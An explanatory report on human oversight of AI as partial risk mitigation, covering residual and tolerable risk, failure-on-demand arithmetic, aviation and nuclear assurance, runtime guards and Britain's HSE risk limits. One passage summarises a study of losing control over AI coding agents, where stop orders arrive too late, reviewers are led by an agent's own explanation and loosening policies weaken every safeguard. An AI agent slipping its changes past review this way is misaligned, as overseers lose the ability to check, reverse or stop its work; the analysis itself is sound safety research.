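# Human oversight as partial risk mitigation, and tolerable residual risk in AI

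## What residual risk, tolerable risk and human oversight mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means assigning people to watch an AI system and step in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use it for diagnostic tools, employers for recruitment software, and AI developers for their most capable general-purpose models. Oversight can lower a system's risk, but some risk remains, which engineers call residual risk. Somebody has to decide whether other people should live with it. Designers and regulators of aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear power stations faced that decision long before AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

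*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding in the brain. The tool analyses CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability of haemorrhage. A radiologist reads the same scans, reviews the tool's flags and makes a time-critical decision about treatment. Suppose the tool fails to flag a small bleed. The patient gets the right treatment only if the radiologist notices the bleed without a flag, trusts that reading over the tool's low score, and corrects the report in time. Having a radiologist guarantees a second reading, but that reading has only some probability of catching the bleed.

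### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote it for committees that draft safety standards. Five of its terms matter most here.

| Term | Meaning in Guide 51 | In the brain-scan case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | Brain damage or death from an untreated bleed |
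| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A tool that misses some bleeds |
| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How often missed bleeds injure patients, and how badly |
| Residual risk | The risk remaining after risk reduction measures are in place | The injuries to expect even with a radiologist reading every scan |
| Tolerable risk | The level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society" | The level of such injuries that society, or a regulator on its behalf, lets remain |

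ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In the hospital, exposure depends on how many patients' scans pass through the tool, and the hazardous event is a missed bleed. The radiologist reading today's scans affects only the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm. The tool misses as many bleeds as it would without the radiologist, and the hospital relies on the radiologist to catch those misses before they harm patients.

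The Guide's examples of risk reduction measures include supervision, protective devices and training. Human oversight therefore counts as one of these measures, and residual risk is what remains after the overseer has acted. Writers on AI do not always use the term this way. Gaube and colleagues use "residual risks" for the risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate, before the overseer has acted, when they explain why Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The choice of definition changes the residual risk a hospital would report. From here on, residual risk means the risk that remains after every measure, including human oversight.

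The Guide's definition of harm leaves out rights, which is a gap when it is applied to AI. A recruitment system that ranks women below equally qualified men may injure nobody and damage no property. Schuett (2022) met this problem in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, when he used Guide 51 to interpret the draft Act's article on risk management. He kept the Guide's definition of risk but widened harm to mean any adverse effect on health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft European standard *AI Risk Management* has the same wider scope. From here on, harm has that wider meaning.

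None of these definitions assumes that a system can be free of risk. ISO/IEC reason that every product contains hazards and so carries some residual risk. They define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and consider it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards. They advise drafters to avoid the word where they can, and to write "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", because readers may take "safety" as a promise. OPSS, the British product safety regulator, similarly writes in its 2021 lexicon of risk terms that mitigation can limit harm "but not usually eliminate" it. On these definitions, a hospital that calls its scanning service safe because a radiologist checks the results is claiming that the remaining misses are tolerable, and it would need evidence of how many there are.

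### Tolerable and acceptable risk

ISO/IEC treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of safety at work, distinguishes them. Its distinction goes back to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on the levels of risk from nuclear power that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992. HSE defined tolerating a risk as living with it for the sake of certain benefits and in the confidence that someone is controlling it properly. People who tolerate a risk do not think it negligible, so they keep it under review and reduce it further if and as they can. An acceptable risk is one that people will take "pretty well as it is".

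HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the idea from nuclear power to work hazards in general. It made clear that a tolerable risk is one society as a whole is willing to live with, though some of the people who bear it may still object to having it imposed on them. The document is still in force. HSE announced in 2025 that it was moving the framework to web pages and did not intend to change its principles. British usage varies, though. OPSS defines the tolerability of a risk as its acceptability, much as the international Guide does.

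If the hospital's rate of missed bleeds is acceptable in HSE's sense, it may leave its arrangements alone, but if the rate is merely tolerable, it has to keep looking for ways to lower it. In practice the HSE and ISO/IEC vocabularies are closer than they look, since ISO/IEC also want the tolerable level reviewed when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement affordable. "Tolerable" is still the better word for AI, because the technology changes quickly and a miss rate that nobody could lower last year may be easy to lower now. From here on, this report uses "acceptable" only where a law or standard does.

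### What counts as human oversight

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as deliberate work by people who aim at "sufficiently mitigating risks" when an organisation uses an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, the two quantities that make up risk in Guide 51. Appointing an overseer, writing a procedure and logging every approval are therefore not effective oversight unless they make harm less likely or less severe.

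Research on overseers cannot alone settle what "sufficiently" means. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where a working group concluded that any threshold of sufficient oversight requires a normative judgment. Oversight is sufficient when the risk it leaves is tolerable, and measurement can estimate that risk but cannot determine how much is tolerable.

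"Deliberate" excludes lucky accidents. A nurse who happens to spot an odd result has prevented harm, but nobody assigned the nurse to look for it, and the hospital cannot count on it happening again. The assigned overseer may also be the system's user. Gaube and colleagues describe roles rather than individuals. In their account, the radiologist who uses the tool to reach a diagnosis also oversees it when overriding a wrong output, while a senior radiologist may audit the diagnoses and a clinical safety officer may watch for drift in the tool's performance. A radiologist who holds two roles still reads each scan only once, so the hospital should not count that reading twice.

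Risk mitigation is only one possible objective of human oversight. In a talk that Langer and colleagues summarise, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg also included accountability and human autonomy. A job applicant, for example, may reasonably want a person to answer for a rejection even if that person decides no better than the software. Such objectives can justify the expense of a human reviewer, but they do not lower the residual risk, and an organisation that relies on them should not claim that they do.

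Oversight takes different forms, and they differ in which harms they can still prevent:

- **Approval of each output.** Nothing takes effect until a person agrees to it, as when a radiologist signs every report before it reaches the ward. Engineers call this a human in the loop.
- **Monitoring with power to intervene.** The system acts by itself unless a person stops or overrides it, an arrangement known as a human on the loop. The Dagstuhl participants discussed a remote overseer for a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The vehicles pass critical situations to the overseer but keep the time-critical decisions, so some errors will be over before the overseer knows of them.
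- **Later review.** Someone examines outputs after they have taken effect, by auditing a sample or because an affected person has complained. A bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment this way. An audit of last month's scans comes too late for a patient whose bleed went untreated, though it may lead to a better tool for the next one.

Some authors would not call all of this oversight. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for operational measures that act before or during a system's operation to prevent failures. In their main distinction, oversight happens after the event or belongs to policy and governance. A radiologist who approves each report, or an operator who halts a system in real time, is then exercising control. The distinction is not strict, since they also use "active oversight" for cases where a person monitors in real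 time and triggers a control. They concede that part of the classification is a management decision. For example, a factory line with a human quality inspector can be classed as an automated line under oversight or as a single system with a human in the loop, but this choice does not change which defective products leave the factory.

Here "human oversight" covers all the forms above, following Gaube and colleagues. The AI Act's concept is narrower. As Lauber-Rönsberg reads it, the Act requires people who are able to intervene to oversee the system while it is in use. The argument for a separate word is partly right, because nobody can prevent a harm without the power to act before it happens. Where that power matters, the form of oversight needs to be specified.

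### How much risk remains

Safety engineers describe a protective measure by how often it fails when someone needs it. A demand is an occasion on which the measure has to work, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the share of those occasions on which it fails. For a radiologist who checks an AI tool, each error by the tool is a demand. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the tool makes 100 errors a year and the radiologist misses one in ten of them:

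100 errors × 0.1 = 10 errors that get through

The oversight is worth a great deal in this example, since it stops 90 errors. It also leaves ten. To turn that count into a residual risk, one multiplies by the harm that an uncaught error does on average:

residual risk = demands per year × PFD × average harm per uncaught error

If one uncaught error in five causes a lasting injury, the hospital should expect two such injuries a year from this source.

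Suppose those 100 errors occur among 10,000 scans. A reviewer who accepts every output without looking will be right 99% of the time but have a PFD of 1, because they stop none of the errors. A high rate of correct final reports therefore reveals little about how well the reviewer catches errors, which can be tested only on the cases in which the tool was wrong.

An overseer can also fail for more than one reason. Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple metric for situations where nothing better exists: coverage × detection × remediation. Coverage is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, detection is the share of those that the reviewer notices, and remediation is the share of noticed errors that someone corrects. The product is the share of errors stopped, and subtracting it from one gives the PFD. Suppose the same radiologist still notices nine errors in ten and always corrects them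 in time, but the hospital sends only half the scans for review. The share stopped is 0.5 × 0.9 × 1, or 0.45, so 55 of the 100 errors now get through even though the radiologist is as skilled as before.

The formula leaves out the errors that oversight adds. Gaube and colleagues warn that human overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own. If the radiologist who lets ten errors through also overrules the tool in four cases where it was right, the total for the year is 14 errors. ISO/IEC similarly ask standards writers to make sure that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

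A mitigation, then, has a failure rate. To guarantee that no error by the tool reaches a patient, the hospital would need a reviewer who never misses one. If the tool makes 100 errors a year, even a reviewer who misses only one in a thousand would miss one every ten years on average. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in any given year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10%.

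## How conventional safety engineering handles risk, and where AI does not fit

A failure rate is useful only once somebody has decided which failures matter and how rare they have to be. Engineers who build flight controls decide this before they write any software, and then have to show that the finished system meets those requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, condense this process into eight steps and ask which of them still work for AI.

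### Eight steps from environment to safety case

Their example is the altitude-hold mode of an autopilot, which keeps an aircraft within some range of a chosen altitude. For that function the steps run roughly as follows:

1. Environment: engineers describe the world in which the autopilot will work. It includes the aircraft's aerodynamics, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors with their ways and rates of failing.
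2. System requirements: they state what the autopilot must achieve in that world, namely to hold the altitude within the range. They do not yet say how.
3. Hazard analysis: they look for circumstances that could lead to harm, such as the autopilot pitching the nose down when nobody has commanded it.
4. Safety requirements: they limit how often such an event may happen, and add rules such as that no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
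5. Requirements validation: they check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. A safeguard can bring hazards of its own, as when a fire suppression system fails, so they repeat the analysis until it stabilises.
6. Specification: they set out how the autopilot will work, for instance which sensors it reads and how it responds to a drop in altitude. Any hazard they discover here goes back to the hazard analysis.
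7. Implementation and verification: they build the autopilot and show that both the specification and the finished software satisfy the safety requirements.
8. Safety case: they argue from all this evidence that the aircraft is safe enough to enter service, and the authorities use the argument to decide.

The first five steps concern the autopilot's effects on the world, and engineers can carry them out with little knowledge of how it works internally. Specification and verification depend on that knowledge.

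### How rigour rises with severity

Safety requirements permit a lower failure rate when a failure would be worse. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). Analysts estimate the risk without the function and compare it with the risk that the regulator or operator will tolerate. The gap between the two determines the level.

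Suppose a chemical reactor without protection would overheat dangerously once in ten years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 5,000 years. An automatic shutdown then has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail on no more than one demand in 500. This is a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.002, which falls within safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

| Level | PFD | Factor by which the function reduces risk |
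|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

These bands apply to functions that are called on no more than once a year. For functions that are called on more often or run continuously, the standard instead limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. SIL 4 allows between one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours and one in a billion.

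Commercial aircraft have a target at the strict end of that range. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) derives it from the rule that a catastrophic failure should not be expected in the whole operational life of all aircraft of one type. The aircraft of a modern type make between 100 million and a billion flights in total, averaging about 90 minutes each. That is up to about 1.5 billion flight hours, so the rule allows no more than about one such failure per billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

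Nobody can demonstrate such a rate by testing alone. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will survive another *n* hours is about 50–50. Even those odds of surviving a billion hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running at once, it would still take more than a century.

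Aircraft engineers get round this by examining the design. If careful analysis makes them 95% confident that the software contains no faults, *n* hours of testing without a failure supports a prediction of roughly 10*n* more failure-free hours. They also do not need the whole billion hours at the start. The first few aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in their first year, which calls for only 10,000 hours of failure-free testing. That year's record then supports the prediction for the next year, when more aircraft are flying. The safety engineer Philip Koopman objects that early passengers bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but reply that the estimated risk is low enough in every period, provided the initial confidence in the design was justified.

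More critical systems need different development methods as well as more effort. For moderately critical systems, operating experience and statistical tests can provide much of the evidence for safety. For the most critical systems, most of the evidence comes from analyzing the design, and testing supplements it.

### Wrong requirements and the 737 MAX

Aviation has become very good at verification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its specification and safety requirements. The methods are fairly elementary, mostly code review, static analysis and testing, but the industry applies them thoroughly and at great expense. The failures have come from requirements validation, where the safety requirements did not cover some hazard, often because an earlier step had described the environment badly or missed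 the hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby give no tally of accidents to support this, so it is best read as the judgement of two experienced specialists.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Its MCAS software lowered the nose automatically when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. In both accidents a sensor gave a false reading, and the software responded as its designers had intended, pushing the nose down repeatedly. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the designers' mistake was that they had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single-sensor fault. Better checks of the code against its specification would not have found this mistake.

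Much AI research aims to make models more accurate or easier to inspect. This would help with verification, which aviation already handles well, but even complete success would not prevent the kind of mistake that caused the 737 MAX crashes. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 research proposal, aims for mathematical guarantees by combining a model of the world, a formal safety specification and a verifier. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it an exception to the weak assurance they find elsewhere, but point out that it covers only three of the eight steps. It does not explicitly include hazard analysis, requirements validation or the safety case, which they regard as the most important steps and the most likely to fail.

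The same applies to the hospital's brain-scan tool. A high score on a test set shows that the tool performs well on similar scans. Somebody still has to ask what happens when the hospital buys a new scanner, or when radiologists start reading unflagged scans last.

### Where the steps break down for AI

Suppose a manufacturer replaces the altitude-hold software with a neural network trained on recorded flights. The environment is the same, the aircraft must still hold its altitude, and an uncommanded pitch-down is still a hazard. The engineers can reuse most of the first five steps, adding any hazards the network introduces.

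Their difficulties begin with the specification. They can describe the network's structure and list its millions of numerical weights, but they cannot tell from the list why the network will pitch down in one situation and not in another. If it performs well on the training flights, they can hope that it will do so on similar ones, but they have no strong way to guarantee it. Image classifiers, for example, can label a picture as something else entirely after a change too small for a person to notice. Bloomfield and Rushby report that techniques for ruling out such jumps work only on fairly simple systems, and that stable output can still be wrong.

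Engineers who don't understand a design have no basis for being 95% confident that it is free of faults, so they lose the tenfold gain that such confidence brings. They would have to rely on testing alone, which would take 115,000 years.

Testing therefore cannot prove aircraft-level safety, but many uses of AI do not need to be that safe. A direct statistical test for a failure rate of around one in a thousand is feasible in principle, but the test cases must be a random sample of real use, someone must know the right answer to each, and conditions in later use must match those in the test. Bloomfield and Rushby say that ordinary AI benchmarks do not meet this standard. A hospital could come closer by choosing scans at random from its own patients and finding out later which patients had a bleed.

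For a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the difficulty arises much earlier, because its developer does not know where people will use it. Hazards lie in the environment where a system is used, so the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies software only as part of a particular aircraft with a particular job. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system, which sometimes adds phrases that nobody spoke. In medical records this can produce a wrong list of prescribed drugs. The same fault in the subtitles of a holiday video would harm nobody, so analysing Whisper alone could not establish how dangerous it is.

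The organisation that builds the application is in a better position because it knows the users and the task, and can remove many hazards by narrowing the system's function. A medical advice service, for example, does not need to let users ask about chemical weapons. Hazard analysis for such systems will need some new questions. In HAZOP, a traditional method, analysts ask what would happen if each output of a system were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive".

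Developers of the most capable models have mostly dealt with the missing environment by considering worst cases, such as help with biological weapons. Bloomfield and Rushby find this approach plausible but complain that nobody explains how the cases were chosen. They would also take a range of ordinary applications through all eight steps, since a minor harm may become intolerable when a popular model repeats it at vast scale. They also see a mismatch between the claims and the evidence. An existential risk might call for a failure rate of 10⁻¹², a thousand times stricter than for aircraft, yet developers often rely on tests by "red teams", who try to provoke bad behaviour. These tests can reveal faults but give very little confidence that none remain.

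### Guards around an unassured component

When engineers cannot show that a component is safe, they can add a simpler one, called a guard or monitor, that checks the first component's behaviour while it runs and intervenes when it breaks a safety rule. The safety case then rests mainly on the guard, which engineers can build and verify by conventional means.

The altitude-hold network could have a guard of this kind. Conventional instruments measure height, speed and pitch, and a short program could compare them with fixed limits. If the aircraft left those limits, the program would disconnect the network and hand control to an ordinary autopilot. The guard would work without identifying why the network had pitched the aircraft down. Bloomfield and Rushby give the similar example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a permitted volume of airspace. A conventional navigation system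 can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back.

A guard can be assured in this way only if the safety rule can be stated precisely, conventional instruments can detect when the system breaks it, and a safe action is still available. Self-driving cars often fail the second of these conditions. The rule against hitting pedestrians is clear enough, but a guard has to locate pedestrians to enforce it. Recognising them usually takes machine learning, which gives the guard the same weakness as the system it checks.

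In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, as "other", as a bicycle and as unknown, and so never correctly predicted her path. A perfect rule for avoiding pedestrians would not have helped, because the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

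A cruder guard can avoid machine learning, for instance by braking whenever radar detects an obstacle ahead. But it covers only some kinds of accident, and people may not accept it if it brakes hard for every cardboard box. Another option is a second AI system, built separately, that checks the first. If each misses one hazard in 10,000 and their misses are independent, together they miss one in 100 million. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against multiplying the rates this way, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail together. No feasible amount of testing can prove that they will not, so although a second system probably improves safety, nobody can say by how much.

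AI can still be useful as an intermediate safety layer. Nuclear plants have an operating control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant inside a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers have assured to a high standard. The limitation system need not be perfect, because it only has to reduce how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown. Similarly, an AI safety layer could reduce how often a car needs its crude but well-assured emergency brake.

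Some outputs of general-purpose models also allow a conventional check. If a model writes a schedule or a piece of software, an ordinary program may be able to test it against the rules, regardless of how the model produced it. No such program can check a brain scan for a missed bleed, because it would need the same skill the hospital bought the AI tool for. So the hospital uses a radiologist as the guard. Bloomfield and Rushby accept human review as a possible runtime check, but warn that people tend either to ignore an automated system or to trust it completely.

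### Counting failures or analysing control

Safety engineers also disagree about how to analyse a system once they have described it. The older approach is probabilistic risk assessment, first used on a large scale in the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. As *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, analysts divide an accident into smaller events, estimate the probability of each, and combine the estimates. A fault tree works backwards from the accident to its possible causes, while an event tree works forwards from a first fault through the safeguards that might stop it.

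Take the altitude-hold function again, with invented numbers. A sensor gives a dangerous false reading once in 100,000 flight hours, a monitor misses one such reading in 1,000, and the pilots fail to recover in one case out of ten:

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁹ accidents per flight hour

The design just meets the aircraft target. But suppose the monitor reads the same sensor as the autopilot. A false reading now deceives both, which is a common-cause failure, and the monitor stops nothing:

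10⁻⁵ × 1 × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁶ accidents per flight hour

The risk is a thousand times higher, although every component is as reliable as before.

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised her field for confusing safety with reliability. As the trade magazine Control reported, she thinks engineers should treat safety as a problem of control rather than of failure. Accidents can happen even when every part works as specified, because the parts can interact in ways nobody planned for. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), she argues that fault trees and standard probabilistic risk assessment rest on assumptions about the causes of accidents that are no longer complete.

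Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as human and automatic controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be unsafe, for example because it comes too late, and what could cause that. In the 737 MAX, a command to lower the nose is unsafe when the aircraft is not climbing too steeply, and false feedback from a single sensor can trigger it. Analysts can find this problem without estimating how often sensors fail.

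In partial reply, defenders of probabilities point out that a careful fault tree can include shared causes, and that Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one event depends on others, can show them explicitly. A fault tree that omits a hazard is flawed, but an STPA analyst can overlook hazards too. More importantly, a list of hazards does not show which matter most or whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Jackson and colleagues argue that without numbers nobody can compare risks, enforce a risk limit or measure how much a safeguard achieves.

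For AI, numerical risk estimates also may not be meaningful. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why the usual way of producing them does not carry over. Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers, but a neural network does not divide into parts with separate failure rates. AI systems also change with each release, and a capable system may fail in ways its designers never considered.

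Wisakanto and colleagues nevertheless keep the probabilistic method but make it less precise. Their assessors work through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each judgement in a report card that others can challenge. Broad bands avoid claiming more precision than the assessors have, but they are still wrong if they rest on a wrong assumption.

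Other groups have tried to make finer estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Murray and colleagues that models an AI-assisted attack as a chain of steps. The method starts with historical data on attacks without AI. Experts then use benchmark results to estimate how much a model would raise the probability of success at each step, and repeated random simulation turns their estimates into a range for the expected yearly damage. Jackson and some co-authors have also proposed Bayesian networks for deciding when a risk crosses a set limit.

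Jackson and colleagues also held a workshop with 22 experts, and their account of it acknowledges the models' weaknesses. Most current models assume that the steps of an attack are independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is likely to be good at others. Because a model covers only some of the possible scenarios, its total may be only a lower bound on the risk, which is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Nobody can check the results against past events, as insurers do with flood models, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. Jackson and colleagues argue that the models can still help people choose between safeguards, because two models that give different estimates of the expected damage may still identify the same measure as the one that would reduce it most.

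Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that quantitative estimates are not yet worthwhile for one kind of risk. They study what could happen if an AI company could no longer reliably check, reverse or stop the changes that its own AI coding agents make to its software. They find no accepted way to divide such an event into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and no mature test of a model's tendency to cause one. They therefore apply STPA and two related methods to a generic company reconstructed from public documents.

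Human oversight fails in some of the scenarios. In one, the safety team recognises the danger and orders the agent to stop, but the alert or the internal procedure has taken so long that the harm is already done. In another, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation of its code before or alongside the code itself, and ends up confirming what the agent meant to do instead of judging what it did. The company's policies also govern the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitoring system, so if those policies gradually loosen, every safeguard weakens together. Multiplying the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent would therefore greatly underestimate the company's risk.

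Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any of this happens at a real company. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw the system differently and find other hazards. They decline to rank their findings because, without internal data, a ranking would only look quantitative. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published sketch of an AI safety case and found that it can identify causes of harm that less structured analysis may miss. That is a good reason to use STPA, but the method does not produce a figure for residual risk.

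Failure rates are more uncertain for some uses of AI than for others. The brain-scan tool is used on thousands of patients a year, each of whom either had a bleed or did not, so the hospital can count the tool's errors and the radiologist's misses. The hospital should still analyse the system first, because a study that shows radiologists the flagged scans in a quiet room will not detect a miss caused by a late alert on a busy night. No comparable record exists for loss of control over a company's own AI agents, so an estimate can be no better than a broad range with its assumptions stated. Anyone who gives a precise PFD for the human overseer should have to show where it came from.

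## How safety regulators decide what risk is tolerable

A hospital needs a benchmark to decide whether two lasting injuries a year from missed bleeds are tolerable. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has published such benchmarks since 1988, and hazardous industries in many countries now use them. Railways and makers of medical devices have other rules.

### Where the British limits came from

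Before Layfield's inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, people tended to leave industrial risk to experts. HSE later recalled that many of those experts thought numerical risks were too difficult for the public to grasp. Layfield wanted public opinion to underlie the evaluation of risk, so HSE wrote its response for general readers and started from risks people already faced.

HSE looked at the most dangerous trades and found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran a higher risk. HSE set the limit for workers at 1 in 1,000 and the limit for members of the public at 1 in 10,000, which was then roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It set the lower end of the scale at 1 in a million, about the risk of being electrocuted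 at home, a risk that does not lead people to change their behaviour.

Michael Barnes QC, whose later inquiry examined plans for a new reactor at Hinkley Point, proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general, but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore reflects what engineers could achieve as well as what the public would tolerate.

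### Three regions of risk

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE used the same figures to divide risk into three regions.

| Region | One person's risk of death per year | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public | The activity must stop unless someone can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between that limit and 1 in a million | The activity may continue if the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and its operator keeps it under review |
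| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the operator must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE calls the figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was about 1 in 13,000 in agriculture and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. *Risk Criteria* (Lewis, 2007), a paper on the oil, gas and chemical industries, calls the limits rather lenient for most facilities. A person would have to make 116 hang-gliding flights in a year to face a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Companies often set targets for new plants three to ten times stricter than the limits.

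The limits apply to a person's total risk. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) warn in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* against comparing the limits with the risk from a single accident scenario. Suppose a worker faces ten separate hazards, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of killing them in a given year. Each hazard alone is within the limit, but the total risk is 1 in 200, five times the limit.

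Averages can also hide the people at greatest risk. HSE therefore assesses risk for hypothetical people, such as a child who is always in the house nearest to a nuclear plant. This also prevents an employer from making a dangerous job look safe by replacing the workers every few months. A hospital following the same practice would estimate the risk for patients scanned at night, when radiologists are tired, as well as for the average patient.

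HSE has proposed numerical limits for only a few kinds of risk, mainly risks of death. It offers no comparable figures for lasting injuries or for violations of rights, such as discrimination by recruitment software.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

A limit on each person's risk does not depend on how many people an accident could kill. A plant that exposes each of its neighbours to a risk of 1 in 100,000 meets the limit whether it has 20 neighbours or 20,000. But HSE judges that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one person each.

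HSE therefore has a separate criterion for major industrial sites. The risk of an accident that kills 50 people or more is intolerable if analysts expect such an accident more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE based the figure on a group of installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk that remained after improvements to be just tolerable. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

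HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for chemical sites and since withdrawn, extended this single point into a line on which the permitted frequency is inversely proportional to the number of deaths. An accident that kills 500 or more people may therefore happen no more than once in 50,000 years. Lewis found that national limits for such accidents differed by a factor of more than 100, whereas limits on individual risk were similar.

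Public concern can also lead regulators to act on a low risk. In the late 1990s, the yearly risk of dying in a domestic gas incident in Britain was about 1 in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. HSE still took firm enforcement action because some landlords were endangering their tenants to save the cost of a simple safety check.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

A risk below the upper limit is tolerable only if it is also ALARP. Lewis calls it a common misconception that any risk in the middle region already meets this condition. HSE called the region "tolerable if ALARP" and gave operators two questions to answer: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?"

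The legal test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith, quoted in HSE's guidance for inspectors, said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the measure out only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

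This differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which recommends a measure only if its benefits exceed its costs. Under ALARP, a company may have to pay for a measure that costs several times what it is worth, and to reject the measure it has to prove that the cost is excessive. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

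Most cases lie between these extremes and may need a calculation. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* takes a chemical plant with a remaining life of 25 years and a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. The explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340, 40 of them permanently. At HSE's 2003 values these casualties add up to about £37 million, so the benefit of removing the risk is:

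£37 million × 1/100,000 per year × 25 years ≈ £9,300

HSE thinks a disproportion factor above ten is unlikely in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to justify using a smaller factor. If it accepts a factor of ten and a £40,000 valve would remove the risk, it must fit the valve, even though the valve costs more than four times the benefit. If the only remedy were a £500,000 redesign, which costs 54 times the benefit, the company would not have to do it.

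These calculations depend on a money value for preventing a death, which HSE set at about £1 million in 2001. The figure means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, not that anyone's life is worth £1 million.

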